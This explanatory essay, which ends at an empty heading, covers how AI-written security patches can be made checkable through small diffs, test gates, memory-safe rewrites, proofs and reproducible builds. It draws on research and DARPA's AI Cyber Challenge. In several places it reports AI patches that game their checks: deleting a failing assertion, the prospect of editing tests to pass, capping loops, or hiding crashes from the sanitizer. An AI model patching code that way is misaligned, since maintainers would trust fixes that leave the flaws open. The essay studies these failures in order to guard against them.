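# Requiring AI-written security patches to take a form that can be checked

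## What has to be established before a security patch is accepted

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker make it do what its owners never intended, such as run the attacker's code or hand over private data. A patch is a change to the program's source code meant to fix a vulnerability. Programmers share patches as diffs, which list the lines removed and added. For most of the history of software, one person wrote a patch and another read it. AI agents (language models that can open files, edit code and run programs) now write patches too, faster than anyone can verify that they are correct. One response is to accept an AI-written patch only if it comes in a form that is easier to check: a small change, a change that passes set tests, a rewrite in a language that rules out memory errors, a fix with a machine-checked proof, or a program that independent parties can rebuild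 bit for bit.

Part of the pressure comes from the number of new vulnerabilities. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI-written patches, reports that the US National Vulnerability Database published 40,009 new entries in 2024, up 38% on the year before.

### From report to installed program

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, divides the life of a fix into six phases. Someone discovers a flaw and then reports it to the software's vendor (the maintainers, in an open-source project). The vendor confirms the report and ranks it against others, then prepares and tests a fix. The parties publish the flaw and the fix, and the people who run the software install the fix. The decision to accept a patch comes in the fourth phase, when the vendor writes the fix and the original reporter often confirms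 it.

Organisations can take a long time to install a patch after its release. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists the usual reasons: an organisation waits for a scheduled outage, tests the patch itself, or has to update other software first. Managers also fear that an update will break something, and a vendor whose patches do so gives its customers a reason to wait longer next time. Waiting usually becomes riskier once a flaw is public, because attackers are then more likely to write exploits for it.

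Much of the research on automated patching concerns C and C++, which do not stop a program from writing past the end of an array. The C standard calls this "undefined behaviour" and does not specify a result, so the program may crash, damage a neighbouring value or appear to work. A sanitizer detects such errors while the program runs. AddressSanitizer, part of the open-source LLVM compiler project, adds checks during compilation that halt the program the first time it accesses memory outside an array or memory it has already released. The checks roughly double the running time, and LLVM's developers do not intend them for production software, so they are suited to testing.

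A fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, usually by altering earlier ones that reached new parts of the code, and runs the program on each. Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a service that runs fuzzers and sanitizers together on open-source software, had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025. An input that sets off the sanitizer can serve as the proof of vulnerability, the input or short program that triggers the flaw. Many papers call this a proof of concept, but *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reserves that term for a working attack, which is stronger evidence than a crash.

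### Three obligations

Let P be the old program, P′ the patched one, and V the set of inputs that trigger the flaw. A correct patch then has three obligations:

1. No harm: for every input in V, P′ does no harm.
2. Preservation: for every input outside V, P′ behaves as P did.
3. Intent: for every input in V, P′ does what the developers want it to do.

The intent requirement includes the no-harm requirement, since no developer wants corrupted memory. They are listed separately because a sanitizer can detect many kinds of harm without information about what the developers wanted, whereas intent has to come from a person or a document.

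A patch can stop the reported crash and still fail any of these obligations. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that failed the no-harm obligation in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. The compiler packed function arguments wrongly in one case, and the component that ran the compiled code then read memory out of bounds. An AI agent added a check where the crash occurred, in the routine used by the reported string operation. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation on arrays still caused an out-of-bounds read because the compiler still packed its arguments wrongly. People also write incomplete fixes, and Wang and colleagues point to one in PyYAML, a Python library, that later let attackers run code.

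*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes a candidate patch for OpenSC, a smart-card library, that failed to preserve the program's behavior. The original code turned a name into a number and used that number as an array index without checking its upper limit. The patch reversed a condition by mistake, so the program refused every name it could read correctly. The patched program still compiled, passed the developers' tests and no longer crashed on the proof of vulnerability.

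It is harder to establish that a patch preserves the intended behavior. PHP's `range()` function builds a list of numbers, and the call `range(9.9, '0')` used to crash it. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-written patch that raises an error when the two arguments differ in type. The patch prevents the crash and passes the existing tests. But PHP's documentation says the function converts mixed arguments to numbers, so the correct result is ten numbers counting down from 9.9 to 0.9. The test that the maintainers wrote with their own fix exposed the difference.

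Preservation, as stated above, is a little too strict. Sarker and Lahiri found real developer patches that break it on purpose. In another OpenSC fix, the crash occurred only when a return code was zero, yet the developers also changed what happened for negative codes, which had never caused a crash. So a change of behaviour outside V is a reason to examine a patch, but the patch may be fine. The reviewer also has no list of V's members. In practice, an input counts as harmless if the program ran on it without a visible crash or a sanitizer report, but some harm produces neither.

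Usually the reviewer starts with a proof of vulnerability, which is a single member of V. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system for finding and fixing flaws, and reports a careful check of its patches. The input that triggers the flaw must work on the old program, fail after the patch is applied, and work again after the patch is removed. All 23 of the system's patches passed. This shows that the patch caused the change in behaviour, but only for one input per flaw.

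As Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a test suite samples only part of the range over which a program has to work. Adding tests covers more inputs, but still a finite number. One wrong result is enough to show that a patch is wrong, but even a thousand right results don't show that it works on the remaining inputs. A proof covers every input that its statement ranges over, but only for the property in the statement.

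A "plausible patch" is one that passes the checks applied to it, whether or not it is correct. Plausibility therefore depends on which checks are used. Yu and colleagues found that 42.3% of the patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests failed the maintainers' new test. Manual inspection of patches from one repair system, *ContraFix* (2026), found 77 that had passed a benchmark's checks but were wrong. Of these, 44 fixed the flaw only in part and 33 broke valid behaviour.

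### A name in a 16-byte buffer

An invented example helps show the benefit of each required form. The following C function copies a name into a 16-byte buffer.

```c
char buf[16];

int store_name(const char *name) {
    size_t i = 0;
    while (name[i] != '\0') {
        buf[i] = name[i];
        i++;
    }
    buf[i] = '\0';
    return 0;
}
```

C ends a string with a zero byte, so the buffer has room for a name of at most 15 bytes. V is the set of names of 16 bytes or more. Suppose the proof of vulnerability is a 100-letter name, and the maintainers want the function to reject names that are too long by returning −1 and keeping the old name. Here are five candidates.

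The one-line bounds check adds `if (strlen(name) > 15) return -1;` at the top of the function. It meets all three obligations, and its size makes two of them easy to check by eye. Long names never reach the copying loop (no harm), and names of up to 15 bytes go through the same code as before (preservation). To check intent, the reader still has to ask the maintainers, because the line would be wrong if they wanted long names cut to fit. A reader can also miss an error in a small diff. With 16 in place of 15, the patch still blocks the 100-letter name, but a name of exactly 16 bytes gets through and its closing zero lands one byte past the end of the buffer. Wei and colleagues, among others, favour small patches, and hold that a good patch changes only what is necessary to eliminate the flaw.

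Now suppose the line reads `if (strlen(name) > 8) return -1;` instead. The patched code rejects every dangerous name, as the maintainers wanted, but it also rejects every harmless name of 9 to 15 bytes. If the project's tests use only "Ada" and "Linus", this patch passes them all. Tests make all three obligations easy to check, but only for the inputs and expected results that somebody wrote down. Yu and colleagues call test suites the predominant way of validating automated repairs, in research and in practice, and suggest that this is partly because projects already check human patches in a similar way.

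The Rust rewrite replaces the whole function. In the Rust programming language, an out-of-bounds array access halts the program in an orderly way instead of writing to adjacent memory. A reviewer can therefore rule out the overflow without studying the loop, provided the code avoids sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's duties. It is harder to check that the rewrite preserves the function's other behavior, because no line of the old function survives. Halting may also be harmful if the program is a server that other people depend on. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency have both urged software makers to move to memory-safe languages such as Rust.

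The fourth candidate comes with a proof that the index `i` stays below 16 at every write. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. The proof covers every possible name, including one of exactly 16 bytes, so no harm is easy to check for this overflow. The proof does not establish the other two obligations. The patch that refuses every name over 8 bytes has an equally good proof, and so would a function that stored nothing. To establish preservation, someone has to state and prove a relation between the new program and the old one, called refinement. Researchers in formal verification favour patches with proofs, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded their work.

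Finally, two independent parties compile the same source in the same specified environment and compare the resulting binaries, the files that computers run. A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source, so whatever a reader, a test or a proof has established about the source also applies to the program people install. It does not make any of the three obligations easier to check, because a bad patch produces matching binaries just as a good one does. The main advocates of this practice are the Reproducible Builds project and the developers of the Debian operating system.

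### The trusted base and the two costs

A maintainer who accepts an AI-written patch because the model is usually right is trusting the model. Requiring the patch to take a checkable form moves that trust to a trusted base, which is everything that must be right before anyone should believe a check's result. For a small diff, this is the reader and their understanding of the surrounding code. For tests, it is the inputs, the expected results and the software that runs them. For a Rust rewrite, it is the compiler and any unsafe sections, and for a proof, it is the checker and the wording of the theorem. Two parties who rebuild a binary with the same compiler are trusting that compiler, because a corrupted one could give both of them the same bad result.

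Proof checkers and compilers are attractive because people can examine them once and then use them on thousands of patches, whereas every patch from a model is new. This only works if the patch cannot affect the checks applied to it. Wu and colleagues recount an early study of automated repair that used the patched PHP interpreter to help decide whether its own tests had passed. An agent with permission to edit the test files could similarly influence the verdict on its own patch. Patches can also interfere with checks inside the program. Yu and colleagues found that about a tenth of the patches that passed even the maintainers' new tests got round a check instead of fixing the cause, for instance by deleting the assertion that had failed.

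One drawback of requiring patches to take a particular form is that it can reduce patch coverage, the share of known flaws for which a patch of that form can be produced. If a project knows of 100 flaws and can get an acceptable patch for 60 of them, coverage is 60%, and the other 40 stay open or go back to a person. Coverage also depends on who or what writes the patches, and spending more money does not always raise it. Shen and colleagues required patches to block a range of triggering inputs and to match a reference fix on harmless ones. For 67 of the 213 flaws, none of the 11 agents they tried produced such a patch, and performance levelled off well before the agents reached the spending limit.

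The other drawback is the time needed to produce a patch in the required form and to check it. Software vendors took 52 days on average to fix a flaw in 2021, according to figures from Google's Project Zero that Shen and colleagues cite. A stricter requirement can add to that, and the added days are most dangerous when the flaw is already public. But it can save time later if it catches a patch that would otherwise need a second fix and a second round of installation.

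## Limiting a patch to a small change

The simplest restriction on a patch is a limit on how much it may change. A reviewer can think about every line of a ten-line diff, which nobody does with a thousand lines. The code outside the diff is unchanged, so any reasons for trusting it mostly still apply. A team that receives fifty AI-written patches a day can then focus on the changed lines.

A small patch can still affect untouched code that depends on the code it changes. In the buffer example, `store_name` always returned 0 before the patch, but the one-line bounds check makes it return −1 for a long name. A caller that ignores the return value will carry on as if the function had stored the new name, and may display the previous user's name. The diff doesn't include that caller, so the reviewer has to look up the callers separately.

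### The stable-kernel rules

The Linux kernel has limited the size of patches to its "stable" releases for two decades. These releases receive only fixes, while new work goes into the main version, called mainline. Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* lists the conditions a patch must meet. The same fix, or an equivalent one, must already exist in mainline. The patch must be "obviously correct and tested", and it "cannot be bigger than 100 lines, with context". It must also fix a real problem, such as a crash, data corruption or a security issue, or just add a device ID. Spelling corrections do not qualify, and neither do fixes for theoretical race conditions unless the submitter explains how someone could exploit them. An older version of the documentation also required a patch to "fix only one thing", but the current list omits this.

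"Context" means the unchanged lines that a diff shows around each change, by default three above and three below. An isolated one-line edit takes up seven lines, so fourteen such edits nearly use up the allowance. A single block of 94 new lines also fits within it. The rule therefore limits how scattered the edits in a patch can be, as well as how many there are.

Kernel developers have argued about the 100-line limit from the start. When Greg Kroah-Hartman proposed the rules in March 2005, one developer on the kernel mailing list (2005) called the limit "silly", asked what would happen when a security fix needed 150 lines, and suggested requiring "the minimal and safest change" instead. In practice the limit has been loose. Kroah-Hartman (2020) wrote on the same list that stable releases do take longer patches, such as the fixes for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and asked whether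 he should refuse a real fix for being 101 lines long. In 2022 Pavel Machek complained that "way bigger patches are often seen". Bagas Sanjaya (2022) replied that hundreds of lines are acceptable if they make up one logical change.

The 2020 exchange began with a patch of about 120 lines that a bot had selected for a stable release. Paolo Bonzini objected that the larger a patch is, the more one should trust its submitters and maintainers over a bot. On this view, a person has to decide on any patch over the size limit. For AI-written patches, that seems better than banning everything over the limit, which would leave a flaw open just because its fix is long.

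Reviewers of a stable Linux kernel release normally have 48 hours to approve or reject each patch, but according to the kernel documentation, patches from the kernel's security team can skip that cycle.

### Lines, places, kinds of edit and protected files

A project can limit how many lines a patch changes, where it changes them, what kind of edit it makes, or which files it touches.

A program can enforce a limit on the number of lines in a patch without understanding the code, but a short patch can still make a large change. Raising the version number of a library changes one line of the project and may bring in thousands of lines of new code. An agent can also get around the limit by splitting a long patch into several short ones.

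A project might allow edits only inside the faulty function. The reviewer then knows where to look, but someone must first identify that function. A sanitizer reports where the error appeared, but the cause may be elsewhere. In the mruby case from Shen and colleagues, the error appeared in a string routine but the bug was in the compiler, so a patch confined to the routine could not have fixed it.

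**Kind of edit.** The strictest version allows only an added check that returns an error early. This makes the reviewer's reasoning unusually simple. Suppose the check stands at the top of the function, has no side effects, and returns a harmless error whenever some condition C is true. Whenever C is false, the old code runs exactly as before. Then:

- the patch stops the flaw if C is true for every input in V (the inputs that trigger it);
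- it preserves the old behaviour if C is false for every input outside V.

The patch does both if C is true for every member of V and for nothing else. In the buffer example, `strlen(name) > 15` passes both tests. Changing the 15 to 16 makes it fail the first test, and changing it to 8 makes it fail the second.

Allowing patches only to add lines would exclude many security fixes. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2018) reports on about 4,000 security fixes from 682 open-source projects. Only about 23% of them consisted entirely of added lines. The others changed or deleted existing code, though some may only have tightened an existing condition, which a looser rule could permit.

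An added check can also fail if it is in the wrong place. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 26 Linux security fixes that were incomplete or mistaken. In one, the developers put a length check after a statement that could exit the loop, so some inputs never reached the check. Another fix did not release all the resources it had allocated, which created a new denial-of-service flaw (one that lets an attacker make the system unusable).

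**Protected files.** A project can forbid an agent to change tests, build scripts and lists of dependencies. This prevents a patch from altering the tests used to check it, or from switching off a compiler check through a build script. The rule is easy to enforce because a program only has to compare the names of the changed files with a list. Fixing some flaws requires a new library version or a different compiler setting, so the project also needs a separate process in which a person approves those changes. New tests can go through the same process.

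### Measuring the size of an edit

Line counts are crude, so researchers often use edit distance. The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For code it makes sense to count tokens (names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks) instead of characters, so that a long variable name costs no more than a short one. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, remove comments and formatting, then divide the distance by the length of the longer version:

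d(X, Y) = Lev(X, Y) / max(|X|, |Y|)

Let C be the faulty code, G a known minimal repair and M the model's repair. The excess edit distance is then

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

A positive value means that the model changed more than the minimal repair does.

The body of `store_name` has 39 tokens. The line `if (strlen(name) > 15) return -1;` adds 13 and leaves the others in order, so the distance is 13 and d = 13/52 = 0.25. Now take a more elaborate patch, which puts these lines at the top of the function:

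```c
if (name == NULL) return -1;
size_t len = strlen(name);
if (len == 0) return -1;
if (len > 15) return -1;
```

They add 38 tokens, so d = 38/77, or about 0.49. With the one-line check as the reference repair, the excess is about 0.24.

| Patch | Tokens added | d | Excess | Stops every overflow | Keeps every harmless name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One line, limit 15 | 13 | 0.25 | 0 | yes | yes |
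| One line, limit 16 | 13 | 0.25 | 0 | no | yes |
| One line, limit 8 | 13 | 0.25 | 0 | yes | no |
| Four lines | 38 | 0.49 | 0.24 | yes | no |

The four-line patch rejects an empty name, which the old function accepted. A test suite that uses only "Ada" and "Linus" would not reveal this change. The extra lines also give the reviewer more to check, such as whether any caller passes an empty name on purpose. But the three one-line patches have the same edit distance and only one is correct, so edit distance is at best a measure of how much there is to check.

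### Over-editing

Zhu and colleagues call it over-editing when a working repair changes more code than the minimal fix requires. To measure this, they needed problems whose minimal fix was known, so they took 400 short Python functions with tests from the BigCodeBench benchmark and planted one or two small errors in each, such as a reversed condition or a wrong index. The minimal fix is to undo the planted errors, which changes at most two lines.

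Many models changed far more code than the fix required. One function had an off-by-one error that could be fixed by changing a single line. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation and code to resample a curve. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

The researchers first asked models to fix the function, then repeated the request with an added instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. With the instruction, excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, averaged over 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 combinations. Edit distance fell most for the models that over-edited most. For GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, it fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits,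 hardly changed.

The higher pass rate is the more surprising result, since trying to change little might be expected to make a model fix fewer bugs. It may not carry over to security patches, though. The experiment used bugs injected into functions of about ten lines, not vulnerabilities, and every bug had a tiny fix by construction, so an instruction to edit sparingly was unlikely to rule out the right repair. When the right repair requires extensive changes, the same instruction might lead a model to stop too early, but the experiment didn't include such cases.

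Some large edits are justified. The researchers inspected 100 repairs with high excess and found unnecessary changes in 82.3% of the cases they could decide. The remaining 17.7% were legitimate alternative fixes.

Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs and chose the one in each pair that was easier to review. Excess edit distance predicted the majority's choice in 94.8% of the decided cases. This is good evidence that people find small edits easier to review. The usual argument for small diffs also assumes that reviewers catch more mistakes when a patch is easier to review. That is plausible, but this comparison did not test it, because the developers were not looking for planted mistakes.

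Developers can also train a model to make smaller edits. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, trained models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of faulty and repaired programs. Their method gives extra weight to the tokens that the repair leaves unchanged, so the model learns to copy existing code unless a change is needed. Compared with ordinary training on such pairs, it raised the share of first attempts that passed the tests by up to 65.6% in relative terms and cut average edit distance by up to 32.6%. The absolute pass rates were still low. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, one of the models passed on 10.1% of first attempts, compared with 5.9% under AdaPatcher, an earlier training method, and the median edit distance was 42 instead of 61. These too were mostly ordinary bugs, and passing the tests shows only that a patch is plausible.

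### Smaller repairs that fix less

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) found a less convenient relation between patch size and success. It studies configuration files that set up cloud services, where a wrong setting can expose data. A scanner called Checkov flags insecure settings, and a language model then tries to repair the file. Chauhan counts a repair as verified if the file still parses, the scanner no longer reports the target problem, and the scanner reports no new kind of problem. Patch size is not one of these criteria and is measured separately as the diff ratio, the number of changed lines divided by the number of lines in the original file.

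The main experiment tested three models on 50 files written in Terraform. The "plain" prompt only asked the model to fix the security problem. The "structured" prompt named the scanner's rule and the affected part of the file, and required an answer in a fixed format. In the third arrangement, the model started from the structured prompt and could try twice more after seeing the scanner's results. The ranges below cover the three models.

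| Prompt | Verified repairs | Median diff ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 44–50% | 0.162–0.478 |
| Structured | 32–42% | 0.067–0.086 |
| Structured, with scanner feedback | 68–92% | 0.108–0.152 |

Structured prompts gave the smallest repairs but the lowest success rate, which Chauhan describes as a trade-off between minimality and correctness. One proposed cause is that a model told about one part of a file repairs only that part and misses the same mistake elsewhere. Even a sound repair of that part then fails verification, because the scanner checks the whole file against the same rule. The other proposed cause is the fixed format rather than the size of the repair. The format made the model put the entire file into one quoted string, where it could easily garble or cut off the text.

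For every model, repairs made with feedback were smaller than those from the plain prompt and succeeded more often, which also counts against a simple trade-off between patch size and success. Feedback on what was still wrong seems to have helped more than freedom to make large edits.

Even a tiny patch can look convincing and be wrong. In the same study, the scanner flagged a server whose disk was not encrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed one word, which stopped the server from receiving a public internet address but left the disk unencrypted. A hurried reviewer might well approve that change. The scanner caught the mistake, and the model added the encryption setting on its second attempt.

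### Real fixes, and fixes that were too narrow

The main objection to a size limit is that a small patch may hide a symptom when fixing the cause needs a wide change. How much this matters depends partly on how large real fixes are. *Investigating Vulnerability-Fixing Commits* (Almeida and Andrade, 2025) reports that fixes for vulnerabilities typically touch few files and few lines. Fixes for ordinary bugs are similar. *Dissection of a Bug Dataset* (2018) covers 395 Java fixes, of which a quarter involved at most two lines and 95% at most 22. A limit of 100 lines would therefore exclude few fixes, although the excluded ones can be important, as with Spectre and Meltdown.

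Vulnerabilities that need long fixes are also harder for AI to fix. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested 319 patches that a Gemini model wrote for 64 Java vulnerabilities. The larger the human fix, the worse the model's patches tended to score (a rank correlation of −0.33). The length of the vulnerable code made no clear difference. If this holds for stronger models, a size limit would exclude fewer correct patches than the number of long fixes suggests, because many of the excluded patches would have been wrong anyway. The study used one model and a very brief prompt, so I would not rely on it heavily.

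Small patches can still be incomplete. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 12% of security fixes are incomplete or introduce a new flaw. In the 26 Linux cases they studied, the incomplete first fix added 33 lines and deleted 11 on average, across two or three files, and a few large patches raised those averages. Because the study has no matching sample of successful fixes, it can't show whether small patches fail more often than large ones.

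The causes that Liu and colleagues identify only partly fit the objection. Some developers mistook the symptom for the cause. In one case, they tried to stop the kernel from following a null pointer, when the bug called for a lock to keep two operations from interfering with each other. In another, they removed an assertion that was crashing the system, which introduced a bug that made the kernel free the same memory twice. Developers typically had to withdraw such patches and write different ones.

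Other developers understood the cause but missed a second place where it applied. One fix corrected several Linux file systems but missed tmpfs, which keeps files in memory, and a follow-up patch made the same small change there. Follow-up patches in the collection were on average slightly smaller than the first fixes, so completing a fix doesn't always require a big rewrite. Developers may instead need to search more widely before writing the patch. A short diff doesn't help the reviewer find the missed places, because it shows only the lines that changed.

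A developer can diagnose a vulnerability correctly and still make a mistake in the patch. One developer initialised the same field twice and left another, whose name differed by one digit, uninitialised. The kernel leaked data through the uninitialised field for 1,564 days before anyone corrected the mistake. Most of the incomplete fixes were discovered within 50 to 200 days. Woo and colleagues (2025) warn that, in the meantime, developers may assume the partly repaired software is safe.

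Trail of Bits (2025), a security company, reports that its AI system Buttercup submitted the longest patch in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, at over 300 lines. Buttercup also scored with a patch that changed a single line. A strict 100-line limit would have rejected the long patch before anyone read it. Trail of Bits takes the length as a sign that Buttercup understood complex code, but GPT-5.4's 60-line answer to a one-line bug suggests that the patch may have been longer than necessary. A maintainer who receives a long patch can ask the agent for a shorter one that passes the same checks. If several attempts fail, there is at least some reason to think the fix needs the length, and a person can start reviewing it.

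## Requiring every patch to pass set tests

When maintainers ask an agent for a patch that passes certain checks, they usually mean tests. A program can run tests without anyone reading the diff, which suits a project that receives many patches a day. Tests can also tell apart patches that a size limit cannot. The three one-line patches to `store_name` had the same edit distance, but testing them with a few well-chosen names is enough to show that two are wrong.

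### Five stages

A thorough check builds the patched program, runs the proof of vulnerability, runs the project's existing tests, tries other inputs that a fuzzer found to trigger the flaw, and finally runs the tests the maintainers wrote for that flaw. Many repair tools stop after the existing tests.

Building the program shows only that the patch compiles. It samples none of the three obligations, but the later stages can't run without it.

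The gate then runs the proof of vulnerability on the old program, to confirm that it triggers the flaw, and on the patched one. This checks the no-harm obligation, usually on only one input. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, run each trigger ten times, because some flaws appear only in some runs. They also count only crashes caused by the flaw, because a program that refuses a malformed file may exit with an error code, which is often correct.

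*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large patching competition, describes two flaws that could make these tests misleading. One, in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second execution, so systems that ran the trigger only once rejected it as invalid. The other, in the video decoder dav1d, was an integer overflow that AddressSanitizer does not detect, so a test using only that sanitizer would have reported no error even on the unpatched program.

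Regression tests, which existed before the patch, check on a sample of inputs that the patch keeps the program's other behavior unchanged. They can hardly ever check that it fixes the vulnerability. A test using an input that crashed the old program would have failed before anyone wrote the patch, so even a patch that changes nothing passes all the regression tests.

In the fourth stage, a fuzzer alters the proof of vulnerability and looks for inputs that still crash the patched program. This tests the no-harm property again on a sample of additional inputs. PatchBench, the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, has a similar requirement. Fuzzing can reveal mistakes like the mruby patch that protected strings but left arrays exposed, provided the fuzzer happens to try an array.

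The last kind is the developer's test, which maintainers write for the fix. These tests specify the correct result for the trigger or similar inputs, so they check intent and some of preservation on those inputs. Yu and colleagues describe three common designs. Some tests compare the program's output with a stored copy. Others call a library's functions one at a time and check each return value. Tests for interpreters, such as Python's, are often scripts that check their own results. Developers usually write a developer's test by running the fixed program on the trigger and recording what it does. A new flaw therefore won't have one before it is fixed unless somebody works out the correct behaviour first.

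The buffer example shows what each stage adds. Suppose the maintainers' test checks that the function stores a 15-letter name, and that it rejects a 16-letter name and keeps the old name. All four patches below compile.

| Patch | 100-letter name | "Ada" and "Linus" | 16-letter name from a fuzzer | Maintainers' test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject names over 15 letters | pass | pass | pass | pass |
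| Reject names over 16 letters | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Reject names over 8 letters | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Cut long names to 15 letters | pass | pass | pass | fail |

A gate that stopped after the regression tests would accept all four patches. Fuzzing rejects one wrong patch, and the maintainers' test rejects the other two. But if the maintainers' test had included only the 16-letter name, the patch with the limit of 8 would have passed every stage.

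### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of this requirement was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in C and Java projects without human help. The projects were real open-source software, and the organisers planted flaws in many of them. For the contest, DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a flaw as a bug that some input can trigger to cause a crash through a supplied harness, a small program that feeds data to the code under test.

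A patch was worth up to 6 points and a proof of vulnerability up to 2. Both lost value with time, according to the multiplier

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time).

Teams had 12 hours to examine a whole project or 6 hours to examine a recent change. A patch submitted three hours into a 12-hour task had τ = 0.875 and earned 5.25 points. A patch submitted at the deadline earned 3 points, which was still more than the earliest possible discovery could earn.

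In the semifinal, a team had to find its own trigger before it could submit a patch, and the organisers tested the patch on that one input. They changed both rules for the final. They pooled the crashing inputs from all seven teams, added their own, and sorted them by the flaw each triggered. A patch had to stop every input in its group. A team could therefore lose the points for a patch because of a rival's input that it couldn't see in advance. This works much like the fuzzing stage, with the advantage that several independent systems searched for the inputs.

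Teams could also submit a patch with no proof of vulnerability. Such a patch scored if it stopped the inputs that other teams or the organisers had found. This helped systems that could recognise a flaw but not construct an input to reach it.

Patches also had to pass functional tests, which could include the project's public tests and new ones written by the organisers. A patch that failed them earned nothing but was not penalised, since developers routinely revise a patch after a failed test. DARPA forbade patches that edited the tests or the harness. It also forbade fixes that hide a problem, such as removing every call to `free` to stop a double free (releasing the same memory twice) or starting a new process so that the sanitizer misses the crash.

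Wrong submissions reduced a team's score for the task through an accuracy multiplier,

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate. With r at 0.9 the loss was negligible, and with r at 0.5 it was about 6%. This is much more forgiving than a maintainer would be. Suppose a team had three accurate submissions worth 12 points and was considering a doubtful patch. If the patch was wrong, r would fall to 0.75 and the team would lose about 0.05 points. If it was right, the team would gain up to 6. Submitting it made sense even with a one-in-fifty chance of success. A maintainer who accepts a wrong patch loses much more than that, because the flaw stays open while everyone believes it is closed.

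### What the finalists fixed

The final ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for calls to language models. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws in the scored projects, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to the organisers. The systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 12 of them.

Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the triggers and sanitizer reports for all 63 planted flaws to judge how hard the flaws were. The agents were Claude Code, a general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a small agent designed for security patches, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between them they correctly patched 36 flaws. The competition systems patched 27 of those and 16 that neither simpler agent could fix. They missed the other nine of the 36, which the researchers attribute mainly to missing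 triggers, crashes and scheduling problems in systems that had to run unattended for days.

To check the tests themselves, the researchers in the same experiment built each patched program, ran the trigger and the functional tests, and had two people review every patch that passed. The reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 passing patches from Claude Code and 26 of the 57 from MultiRetrieval. The model calls cost about $340 in total, while the manual review took two person-weeks.

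Some of the rejected patches left vulnerable code in place. Mongoose, a networking library, keeps a merged copy of its source files. The sanitizer reports listed only the separate files, so the agents patched those and missed the merged copy. Other patches broke behaviour that the tests did not cover. One for the image library libavif produced wrong colours at edges because it mishandled the neighbouring pixel values needed to convert each pixel's colour. Another made a Java compression library change relative links to absolute ones when unpacking an archive. When a program could loop forever, agents often set a fixed limit on the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch added a stray `break` that made part of an encoding routine unreachable.

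Patch accuracy varied widely among the competition systems. Artiphishell, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, reached 100%. Atlantis, the winner, reached 83.8%, Buttercup 79.2%, RoboDuck 31.7% and FuzzingBrain 23.3%. The low figures came largely from bursts of bad submissions on one or two projects. They also overstate how often the patches themselves were wrong, because the competition counted surplus patches for the same flaw as inaccurate. The more accurate systems tended to test against several triggers, fuzz the result, or have a model review it. That supports the fourth stage, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the teams differed in many other ways. RoboDuck lost 16.3 points to the penalty and dropped from second place to third.

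### Two patches for one PHP crash

The faulty patch for PHP's `range()` function, described earlier, passed the project's existing tests. The code shows why they could not have caught it.

PHP records the type of a value as a number: 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. If either argument's type number was 6 or more, `range()` entered its code for strings, where it added the two type numbers. A sum below 12 was supposed to mean that one argument was not a string, so the function then switched to its code for numbers. But the type numbers of a floating-point number and an array add up to 12, so `range()` stayed in the string code, and PHP tried to read the floating-point number as a string.

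The developers changed one line, replacing the sum with a check of whether either number was below 6. The new check sends mixed arguments to the numeric code, as PHP's documentation specifies. The repair tool kept the faulty sum and, just before the string access, added eight lines that raise an error unless both arguments are strings.

Sources differ on which call used to crash. Le and colleagues give it as `range(9.9, [])`, where the second argument is an empty array. Yu and colleagues reproduce the maintainers' test, and according to its title, `range(9.9, '0')` causes a segmentation fault, a crash from an illegal memory access. The maintainers' title is the better authority. It seems to conflict with the arithmetic, since '0' is a string and 5 plus 6 is only 11, but `range()` probably marks a one-digit string with the number 7 internally. That would also explain why the surrounding code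 compares the type with 7 before it issues a warning.

The answer determines which obligation the bad patch fails. If `range(9.9, '0')` used to crash, it belongs to V, the set of triggering inputs. The patch then fails on intent, and no regression test could have covered the call. If only the array version crashed, the call with '0' was harmless and used to work, and a better regression suite would have caught the mistake. The maintainers' title suggests that the call with '0' used to crash, in which case only a new test could have exposed this patch.

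### How many accepted patches fail the maintainers' tests

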